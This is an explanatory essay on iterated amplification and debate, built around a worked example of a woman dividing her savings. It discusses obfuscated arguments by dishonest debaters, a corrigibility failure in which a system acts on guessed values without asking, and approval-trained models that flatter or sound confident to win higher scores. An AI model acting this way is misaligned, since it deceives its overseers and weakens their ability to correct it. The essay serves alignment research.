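A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if there is a chain of intermediate policies in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Every policy in the chain must be one we can run efficiently, such as a neural network of a certain size. The chain can start from a policy that does nothing, and ideally every policy in the class would be reachable from there. Amplifying that starting policy gives Ana working alone. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, pointed out a gap in the definition. A weaker policy may respond better to amplification than a stronger one, so the right chain might pass through a policy that looks worse than the one before it, and nobody has a way to find it.

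An *obstruction* divides policies into a lower and an upper group, such that no policy in the lower group, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in the upper group. Christiano constructs one by imagining that his brain contains a random function f. The only way to learn the value of f for a string of ones and zeros is to read him the string, one digit per second, and hear his answer. If the whole amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can read him a string of more than N digits, so the copies can't learn f for longer strings, however they organise their work.

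Whether this matters depends on what f contains. If f contained only random digits, a system without it would lose nothing useful. If f contained knowledge about how to make accurate predictions, a system without it might lose out to competitors. The remaining possibility is that f contains information about the person's values.

Ana could have a moral sensitivity that works like f. For example, she might discover that she can't bear a decision only after living with it for months. A thousand copies of her, each thinking for a day, would not find this out. A longer procedure might, or Ana could give away a small part of the money and see how she feels in a year.

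The outcome is harder to predict if Ana lacks the sensitivity altogether. Suppose she has never been lonely and other people's loneliness doesn't move her. Christiano shows that repeated amplification produces policies built entirely out of the person's own responses, approaching a limit much like HCH. If nothing Ana could read or hear in a day would move her, nobody in the tree is moved either.

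Assistants could still make up for part of what is missing. A colour-blind shopper can use a colour meter to find ripe tomatoes. Similarly, Ana's assistants could collect what lonely people have written and learn to predict who is lonely and how badly they suffer. Ana might then begin to care, if she already minds suffering and had never thought of loneliness as a case of it. If loneliness connects with nothing she cares about, more assistants will only give her a more accurate description of something that doesn't matter to her. But then a century of reflection probably wouldn't change her either. If so, amplification would have missed nothing that *she* would come to want, even if the rest of us think she ought to want it. A missing sensitivity therefore obstructs value extrapolation only when longer reflection or experience would have supplied it.

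paulfchristiano accepts that there may be an obstruction of this kind, because a day with a person may be too short to discover what they value, no matter how intelligent the investigator is. He doesn't think it is an important one. A capable system that understands very little about human values could still grasp that people want nothing terrible to happen and want to stay in control. It could keep them safe and learn the rest later. One commenter objected that a system with a crude idea of what counts as terrible could do great damage before anyone used their formal control over it. Even if Christiano is right, his reply is about avoiding catastrophe. It would leave Ana with her savings well protected and no idea how to divide them.

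He was also unsure how much this framing helped, because he thought capability amplification might simply restate the original problem. He recommended the problem to philosophically inclined researchers over machine learning researchers.

### Voting among copies

Splitting a question also creates more chances for error. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a result depends on ten of the model's decisions and a single failure ruins it, the chance of a ruined result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Ana's tree already had nine sub-questions before she split any of them again.

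*Reliability amplification* is the attempt to bring this number down by having several copies do the same piece of work. The simplest version is a majority vote. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each copy independently gets it wrong with probability p. Three copies reach the wrong verdict if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 10%, the chance of a wrong majority among three copies is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. With five copies, it is about 0.9%. In CeSIA's example, making each of the ten decisions by a vote of three would cut the failure rate from 9.6% to about 0.3%, but would take three times as much computation.

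Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is based on the same calculation. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state it for voters who are equally competent, choose between two options by simple majority, and decide independently. Copies of one model that has learned from one person are about as far from independent as voters can be. Before anyone looked at Ana's daughter's accounts, every copy of Ana would have said that her daughter was financially comfortable, so a unanimous vote of a thousand copies would have been no better evidence than asking Ana once.

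Suppose each copy is still wrong on 10% of questions, but on 8% of all questions every copy is wrong because of a shared mistake or prejudice. Their errors on the other questions are independent. Voting removes nearly all of the independent errors and none of the shared ones, so three copies are wrong 8.1% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring the error rate below 8%. Voting can even increase the error rate. If a shared bias makes each copy wrong 60% of the time on a question, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%.

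When the question is about one person's values, the copies usually share the same errors, because they all have Ana's upbringing, memories and quarrel. Small variations, such as telling one copy about the daughter first and another about the son first, can make them a little more independent and would expose answers that depend on wording or order. Other people's votes would be more independent of Ana's prejudices, but they would also be about those people's own values.

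A vote can also suppress a discovery. If two copies weight the son at two, and the third notices the quarrel and says three, the majority will outvote the only copy that noticed it. Christiano's own scheme partly allows for this. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and then each votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. During the discussion, the third copy could mention the quarrel and persuade the others.

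Christiano designed the scheme mainly for rare breakdowns of good will. In *Universality and security amplification*, he supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies is very unlikely to include more than one having such a day, and the others can overrule that one. He doesn't expect voting to help with situations that would lead *every* copy to sabotage the work, such as seeing a clever argument that would persuade any of them to do so.

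### Small messages

*Security amplification* is Christiano's response to that problem. He uses *attack* to mean an input that makes a person stop cooperating. For Ana, it might be a letter in her son's handwriting that makes her so angry that she stops trying to answer the question. Christiano proposes cutting everything into pieces too small to contain an attack. One copy sees a few words of the letter, another sees a short reply about those words, and no copy reads the whole letter. The copies can pass on the rest by pointing to where it is stored.

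This requires the pieces to be simpler than the whole. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely someone would be to arrive at it when making up questions at random:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability of producing Q. Half the time, this imaginary person thinks of a large question and then picks one of its sub-questions. A sub-question that many large questions have in common will therefore turn up often, and count as simple. If every question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as no single larger question accounts for more than 1/32 of the ways it could have arisen. "Does a benefit count for less because it comes later?" easily passes, since it could come from Ana's savings, a transit plan or countless other problems. "Should Ana forgive her son for what he said at the funeral?" almost certainly doesn't.

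Christiano hopes that the simplest attack on one person is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs to ask. Every question could then be split until its parts were safe, and the group would be harder to attack than any of its members. He is sure that his definition of complexity is wrong, but he gives rough numbers. Ten people who each generate a random question every thirty seconds during working hours could test about two million a year, and a deliberate search for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times faster. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know at what size between the two attacks would start to appear.

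In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders calculates that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these limits correspond to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words. An assistant could tell Ana "daughter owes eighty thousand at high interest" at the upper limit, but only "daughter indebted" at the lower. Saunders points out that a person who only ever sees messages from a fixed list could be replaced by a lookup table of their answers. At thirty seconds an entry, Ana would need 95 years without sleep to fill in a table for 10⁸ messages.

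This safety means giving up any knowledge that Ana can use only when she sees the whole question. Wei Dai gave Christiano the example of translation. A good translator can read an entire sentence and translate it well without being able to explain how. If several translators each see only a fragment, the quality drops, and after enough splitting the group may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts the loss and calls the result an "impoverished overseer". He hopes that such overseers could still reason their way to almost anything by working together and drawing on outside expertise.

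Much of what Ana knows about her values may be like the translator's skill. A restricted Ana can judge whether 3 is more than 2.1, and probably whether it is unkind to pay someone's debts. She can't read the letter in which her daughter plays down her troubles and realise from its tone that a large unrequested gift would humiliate her daughter. Nor can she sense that something is wrong with the finished division. The group could consult an unrestricted Ana as its outside expert, but a manipulative letter could still sway her. Saunders concludes that with restricted messages, people would have to work out how to reason explicitly before an AI could learn it from them. The problem made him more nervous about the whole approach.

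Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might claim that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. The judge may finally look at a single pixel. Christiano found that the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a group whose members each see only a small piece could recognise a cat although none of them had seen one. But three rounds is very little evidence, and the game relies on a pixel that settles the dispute. When two assistants disagree about whether a gift would humiliate Ana's daughter, there may be no small fact that Ana can check to settle it.

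Keeping messages small also doesn't prevent harmless steps from adding up to a harmful one. In Christiano's example, a group asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but together they make the system pursue an approximate description of the user, who may no longer be able to correct it. This is a failure of *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to keep the person informed, accept correction and leave the person in charge. Ana's table has the same form. It does no harm while she can read it and change her mind. But if an AI moved the money as soon as the scores were in, the guess of 30% and the weight of three would determine its choice, because none of the four rows is "wait, and ask Ana again". Christiano would have the group ask what it should do *given* that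 this is its best guess about what she wants, so that waiting and asking her again is a possible answer.

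## Can a person's thinking be divided into short, separate tasks?

Amplification only helps Ana if her thinking can be divided into short, separate tasks. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that many people, each working briefly on one piece and seeing little of the rest, can together do what one person does in months of continuous thought. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on AXRP (2021), each round of IDA trains a model to imitate a deeper tree of copies. If there is some thinking that no tree can do, Ana's assistants won't learn it by imitating one.

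### What has to hold

Write T for the time each copy gets, say an hour, and J(q) for Ana's considered judgement on a question q. Amplification can extrapolate her values only if

HCHₙ(q) comes close to J(q) as n grows, while T stays fixed.

A deeper tree adds copies but doesn't give any copy more time. If a line of thought would take Ana three weeks, she must be able to stop after an hour and write a note on her progress, and a copy who spends a few minutes on the note must be able to continue as well as she would have. Ana also has to find a useful way to split the question before she knows the answer, and the replies have to be short enough for her to read. Mistakes must not accumulate faster than the copies can catch them.

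The fact that trees with pointers can carry out any computation helps less than one might expect. If a computer could simulate Ana's brain, a tree of copies could too, by working through it one nerve cell at a time with pencil and paper. But the copies would need a description of her brain that nobody has. They would also only be following instructions, and all the judgement would come from the brain they were simulating.

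### Why values may be harder to divide than sums

Ana can multiply two long numbers by dividing the digits among copies. Seven times eight is 56 whatever the other digits are, so each copy needs only a carried number from its neighbour.

Whether a fact counts for or against an action can depend on other facts, a view moral philosophers call holism about reasons. Suppose Ana's daughter has asked for money. If illness put her in debt, the request is a reason to give. If she gambles, the same request may be a reason to hold back. A copy who sees only the request can't tell which way it counts. Ana could include the background, but she would have to know beforehand which facts matter. If she included everything that might matter, the task would no longer be short.

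Memory causes a similar problem. Every copy has all of Ana's memories, but people need reminders to recall things. Her daughter's letter might remind Ana of a winter when her daughter lived on toast rather than ask for help. A copy given a question about interest rates will not think of that winter.

Feelings are difficult to pass from one copy to the next. One copy can write "this makes me uneasy", but the next copy reads the sentence without feeling uneasy. Skills that take years to acquire are also difficult to pass on, and no copy has time to learn them.

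Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell give further reasons for caution in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They note that people's values are entangled with facts, and that moral judgement draws on many brain areas, with reasoning playing a "restricted but significant role". The right answer may also depend on the community. For example, in a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The fair amount can differ between communities, so nobody could find it by dividing up one person's reasoning.

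### Testing the people first

Irving and Askell wanted researchers to test such schemes on human participants before AI could run them. In 2019, no model could hold a serious argument in ordinary language, but many of the uncertainties were about people, so researchers could have people play the part of the AI.

Their main example was *debate*, a method related to amplification that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Amplification explores a tree of questions, whereas debaters follow one path down the tree, towards the point on which they disagree.

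In the human version of debate, two people who know the answer argue before a third who doesn't, and one of them lies. For a fair test, the lie must be plausible, the full proof must be too long to write out, and the judge must be able to check a few facts. The liar's face and voice must not give the lie away. Irving and Askell suspected that debate might correct a judge's mistakes if the judge is good enough, and magnify them otherwise.

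Their own informal trials showed how much the details of a debate's format matter. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The judge hardly spoke, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

Value questions are harder to test because nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell suggested a partial solution, based on a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs under white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names changed how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. If a few steps of argument reduced the name's effect, they would have reduced a bias.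 Researchers could test amplification in the same way. They could give two groups the same description of a family's finances, mention an old quarrel to only one group, and check whether splitting the question brings the groups' answers closer together.

Irving and Askell worried most about false reassurance. People may be worse liars than a trained AI, so a scheme could pass when tested with people and then fail when used with an AI. Models can now do the arguing, but only experiments with people can show how well people judge.

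### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought had already run a simpler experiment between September and November 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

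A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, so a lack of working time was probably not the main reason they solved so few. Players spent much of that time catching up on earlier work. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read.

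The longest chain had 41 players, or almost seven hours of work. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished. Nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the mistake.

The relay worked better when someone had split off a part of the problem that made sense by itself. On one problem, the players needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that without understanding the rest of the problem.

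These results are weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice, and Ought did not carefully compare them with people working alone. The players also worked one after another on a whole problem, whereas amplification would give each copy its own question. But Ana's copies, like the players, would have to spend time catching up whenever a question depended on a long history, as questions about her quarrel with her son do.

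### Judging one step of an argument

A later experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to a tree. An expert read a film review from Roger Ebert's website and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

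The judges had not read the review, and each judgement concerned a single step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. At least four people judged every step, and the main claim was accepted only if every step passed.

People who saw only the bare claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews, so they had no useful prior knowledge. Ought then analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At its best settings, the method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

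Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. Three other ways of combining the estimates gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. The experiment also could not show that two-level trees did better than one-level trees, although amplification relies on deeper trees doing better.

The errors are more informative than the averages. At one middling setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim said that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, but the clues were scattered through it and no short quotation contained them. In Ought's notation, a claim S could have a probability above 60% given a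 quotation q, and below 10% given q and the full text t:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was in the tone. One paragraph of a review described the small humiliations in a character's life. The paragraph as a whole was positive, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

We should expect this if reasons depend on their surroundings, and it happened even with film reviews, which are far simpler than a family. Ought proposed using larger trees and replacing bare quotations with written explanations. These changes might well help with the high-school activists, since a rebuttal could say that one of them has a degree. It is less clear that they would help Ana with her daughter's letter, because somebody would first have to notice the tone.

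### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, someone who had read the whole review could point to the bad step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a worse case, in which everyone involved can know that an argument is wrong but nobody can say where. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that such a number has factors, but no known fast method finds them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has factors can proceed like this:

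1. Pick some number X, and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.
2. Invite the honest debater to say which claim is false. One of them must be, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.
3. Split whichever range the debate turns to into smaller ranges, and make the same claim about each.
4. Continue until the ranges are small enough for the judge to check. Almost every one of them really does contain no factor, so the check nearly always favours the liar.

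The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as a dishonest one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge can check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the false step. Otherwise, all 20 steps will be correct, as they would be in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to be a problem, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is the harder problem. But they found that debaters could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The liar picks a related claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The liar then defends that claim in the same way, and continues until they either reach a claim that happens to be true or have assumed enough falsehoods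 to support almost anything. The honest arguments were also complicated. Two that Barnes and Christiano had written out less than halfway already had around 30 parts each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to side with the honest debater.

They concluded that this might seriously limit both debate and IDA. Amplification can have this problem even if no one is lying. If Ana's assistants have learned to give answers that people find convincing, they may produce a long, plausible argument whose single error nobody can find.

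The problem also affects true beliefs. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. They may rely on concepts that took years to form, or on a feel for similar cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI model's own reasoning can be short even when the version that people could follow is too long to produce.

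Obfuscated arguments can also be about values. In Ana's last division, the children received £280,000. Suppose that an assistant argues that moving one pound from the children to the fund would do them no noticeable harm and a little good elsewhere. Ana agrees. The assistant makes the same case 280,000 times, and the children get nothing. No step is badly wrong, but each may be wrong by an amount too small to notice. Ana can tell from the result that something has gone wrong, but her copies never see the result if each of them judges a single step.

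### A debate in which doubt is enough

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing what the honest side has to do. One AI, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

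Suppose again that one of 1,000 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. This estimate will almost always be off by only 0.1 percentage points for whichever subclaim the prover picks, so the prover gains almost nothing. A liar can therefore no longer win by hiding a mistake that even the liar can't find.

The main theorem has two halves. *Soundness* means that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, using not too much more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward low. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can secure a known minimum reward against any estimator, if the argument is good enough in two respects. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

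P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose we judge that a drug works if most studies are favourable, and two thirds of them are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. But if a conclusion is true only if all q of its subclaims are, ρ equals q, and the protocol saves little work compared with checking every subclaim.

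The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the two AIs know the same things. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

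In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Barnes praised the mathematics but pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Her examples were honest arguments that depend on every step, and the new rules reject them along with the dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments.

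*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer protocol that works for the same class of problems but makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question. The opponent may object that an argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim to challenge. If the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that most of them don't support, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, so a random challenge has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. With three levels of such splits, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so 300 debates would miss the lie less than 1% of the time, even though the full tree would have about 970,000 endpoints.

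Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to people's answers but not to how they reached them. All earlier theoretical work on debate had made that assumption. Better rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of unstable arguments.

Ana can use stability to decide which parts of her answer to trust. The choice between the pensions and the fund is unstable because a modest rise in the fund's chance of survival would reverse it. But clearing her daughter's debts scored 12, and the fund would score only 7 even if it were certain to survive, so a large error in that chance wouldn't put the fund ahead of the debts. The tree therefore gives her good reason to pay the debts, but much weaker reason to choose the pensions over the fund.

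All of these results assume that the person answers the smallest questions correctly. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias could spoil the full tree before anyone tried to search it efficiently. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption behind this research, that our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. If the quarrel has shaped Ana's small answers, even a perfect protocol will combine them without correcting them.

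### What happened when models split tasks

In an early large test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues cut novels into sections and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of summaries until only one summary was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. Collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

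The final summaries were usually sensible and matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. But they often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir suddenly introduces a woman with breast cancer, then moves on to policy in the Middle East. Her story may have mattered in its own section, but the reason is missing from the summary.

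Those models could read only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so Wu and colleagues had to split the books. Current models can take in a whole novel, which makes it possible to ask whether splitting helps when nobody is forced to do it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens used | Separate calls to the model |
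|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 33.1% | 106 | 1 |
| Reason step by step in one go | 93.2% | 396 | 1 |
| Plan subtasks, then carry out each | 92.3% | 2,443 | 5.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from letting the model reason before it answered. Splitting the work between calls used six times as many tokens and was slightly less accurate. The comparison also favored splitting, because each subtask's prompt included the original question and the earlier results. Under strict factored cognition, the model would have seen either of these only if someone had chosen to pass it on.

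*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both sides the same number of tokens to think with, on questions that require combining several facts. The single model did better. The paper explains this with a theorem from information theory. If C is everything the single model can see, M is the message it would pass to a colleague, and Y is the right answer, then

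I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. The theorem concerns an ideal reader, and a real one with too much to read may do better with a good summary. But if Ana could read the whole letter herself, her copies' notes on it could at best match what she would learn.

Reasoning in one go also splits a task into steps, according to Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*. A choice among 1,000 answers can become three choices among ten, and smaller choices are less error-prone. They found that splitting helps only when the choices are large enough, and that beyond some depth further steps stop reducing the error. Unlike in factored cognition, a single thinker takes all the steps and can look back at them.

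Splitting a task between separate calls has one clear success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a very long task into the smallest possible steps, so that mistakes could be caught before they spread. It corrected errors at each step and discarded answers whose form suggested a mistake. Without this error correction, a model that got one step in 10,000 wrong would have about an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a million steps correctly. The method works when each step has a right answer that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the whole, and when somebody has chosen the right steps. Models left to choose their own steps may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones, according to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025). For example, an assistant could answer every other question perfectly but never ask whether a gift would humiliate Ana's daughter.

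Ana's question has no known answer to score against, unlike a mathematics problem or a factual question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a way to train models on AI feedback. It leaves "fuzzy" tasks without automatic scoring to future work, but says this kind of oversight would be most valuable for them.

For now, the evidence favours using separate copies to look up debts and check sums, and letting one copy think about the family for as long as possible without interruption. This loses some of the protection that short tasks were meant to provide, and Ana will find a day of unbroken reasoning much harder to check than a six-word reply.

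## Distillation: how a fast model is trained to give the slow process's answers

The work takes hours and Ana has to be there, however she and her assistants organise it. She might accept that once, for her savings. But in the next round, her assistants would each be as capable as the whole group was in the last one. If each of them had to repeat the group's work, the total would soon become unmanageable, because with ten questions per copy, each further level of the tree multiplies the work by about ten.

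Distillation trains a model to give the group's answers directly. Ana then needs only ten calls to the model, however many rounds went into training it. Training takes a lot of computation too, but developers do it once per round instead of once per question.

In exchange, Ana loses the tree. As *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* explains, the trained model need not follow the steps that produced its training answers, and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, who wrote the paper, count this as an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be very inefficient. Ana might disagree, since her table showed how much depended on a guess of 30%. She could train the model to write a table with every answer, but the table might have little to do with how the model arrived at its figures.

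### The algorithm of 2018

The three researchers turned the loop into a training procedure. H is again the person and A the current model:

1. Draw a question from a large collection.
2. Have H answer it with A's help. H asks a subquestion, A replies, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H writes the final answer. Save the whole exchange.
3. Use the saved exchanges to train a second model, H′, to predict H's part: which subquestion H asks next, and what H concludes from the replies.
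4. Draw many more questions and let H′ take H's place. Save each question with the answer that H′ and A reach together.
5. Train A to give those answers directly, and return to the first step with the improved A.

In practice the steps run at the same time. At first A replies at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. A learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, A learns those answers as well, and so on. As A improves, the answers it is trained to copy change, so it has to keep learning. H′ has to keep learning too, since the replies it must respond to keep changing.

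H′ makes the procedure practical because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. But A then learns most of what it knows about Ana's judgement through H′ rather than from Ana directly. Ana corrected the weight for her son because she noticed, on one subquestion, that an old quarrel was affecting her answer. If H′ was trained on ten thousand exchanges and only two include such a correction, it may well fail to make one when it works without her, and A will then learn from answers that the quarrel still affects.

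Somebody also has to assemble training questions that cover what people care about and every subquestion that might come up, because A can't help with a kind of question it wasn't trained on. A designer would probably remember to include "How likely is this fund to survive a century?" but might not think of "Would my daughter be ashamed to take the money?"

### Five puzzles and a program in place of the person

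The researchers tested the procedure on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model sees a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and must work out where 5 ends up after, for example, 37 moves. H asks A where 5 ends up after 18 moves, asks where the resulting number ends up after 18 more, and looks up the last move in the table. H never has to follow a long chain, and A only needs to already handle chains half as long.

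H was not a person but a program, with a rule for splitting each kind of puzzle written into it:

| Puzzle | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a number through many moves | Ask about half the moves, twice, and add a single move if the total is odd | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined by other variables | Ask for the two variables it depends on, then combine them | 6,000 |
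| Add up all entries that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step on the way, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

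The puzzles started small and grew whenever A predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. For comparison, the researchers also trained models in the ordinary way, on correct answers. The models trained by amplification learned to solve all five puzzles. They needed at most modestly more training steps than the comparison models. Each question took about twice as much computation, because A and H′ had to work out the training answers first.

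Amplification took much less of the expert's effort than ordinary training. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called the program at most 24,000 times for any puzzle. If Ana spent a minute on each call, 24,000 calls would take her 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Ten million full answers at a minute each would take her 83 years of full-time work. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require much more work from the expert than their puzzles did.

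None of these experiments involved human values. Every question had a correct answer that a computer could check, and the "person" was a program that responded immediately and consistently. The researchers said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

The experiments did settle a more basic doubt, which was whether the model A could learn from answers it had helped to produce, with no outside score to correct it. Training could easily have cycled without improving, or collapsed. It did neither, though the researchers steadied it by using an average of A's recent versions, instead of the latest one, to build the training answers. A was always slightly less accurate than the group it was copying, and that gap could grow over many rounds.

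### Copying answers or earning approval

A learned the puzzles by imitation, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would use reward instead, with Ana and her assistants scoring A's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the two methods *imitative* and *approval-based* amplification. Writing r for an answer to a question q, they train the next model to

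imitation: make −log P(r | q) small, where r is the group's answer and P is the probability the model gives it

approval: make S(r, q) large, where r is the model's own answer and S is the group's score for it

Imitation and score maximisation differ in whether they preserve doubt. Suppose Ana and her assistants consider many slightly different versions of the question of whether she should speak to her daughter before paying off the loans. They say "ask her first" 70% of the time and "just pay" 30% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the same answers at the same rates, so anyone who puts the question to several copies can see that Ana is torn. Now suppose the group scores "ask her first" at 8 on average and "just pay" at 6. A model that maximises the score always says "ask her first", which may well be the better advice but gives no sign of Ana's doubt.

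Imitation can also lose a subtle judgement that is rarely needed. Ana's sense that a large gift might humiliate her daughter may affect only one training answer in 200. A model that misses it still matches the other 199, so its training error barely rises. If a person scores the model's answers instead, they can give a tactless one a very low score, which gives rare mistakes more influence on training.

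Reward also lets the model give better answers than Ana would have written. Recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one, and Hubinger points out that a model trained on approval might come up with ideas that no human would have had. For example, it might suggest that Ana take over her daughter's loans at no interest, so that her daughter can repay her and keep her pride, and Ana might see at once that this is right.

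But a model can also learn to give answers that only *seem* right. Suppose a division scores 7 with a frank note about the fund's uncertain future, and 8 with a confident tone and a kind word about Ana as a mother. Training will favour the second version. Hubinger worries most about bad ideas whose flaws take a long time to show, because until then the method looks better than it is. A flaw in the plan for Ana's fund could stay hidden for a century, because the fund won't spend its money until then.

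The methods also approach different limits. With unlimited data and a large enough model, repeated imitation approaches HCH, in which a person writes every answer. Repeated approval approaches a tree in which people alternate with models that have learned to win their approval, and Hubinger thought it would be hard to guarantee anything about that tree. One way to bring approval closer to HCH is to score each answer by how close it comes to what the person would have said *before* seeing it. But under that rule, Ana would have to mark down the interest-free loan because she hadn't thought of it.

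For extrapolating Ana's values, imitation looks like a better default than reward. It copies her mistakes, but it doesn't search for new ways to impress her. Reward is more useful for parts of the problem where she can check the result, such as finding a cheaper way to refinance a loan.

### The right answers for the wrong reasons

Both methods select a model by its answers, but models with different aims can give the same answers, so Hubinger separates two requirements. *Outer alignment* means that we would be happy with a model that tried to do what its training measures. *Inner alignment* means that training produces such a model. Hubinger also describes inner alignment as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that we can trust them in situations we can't check.

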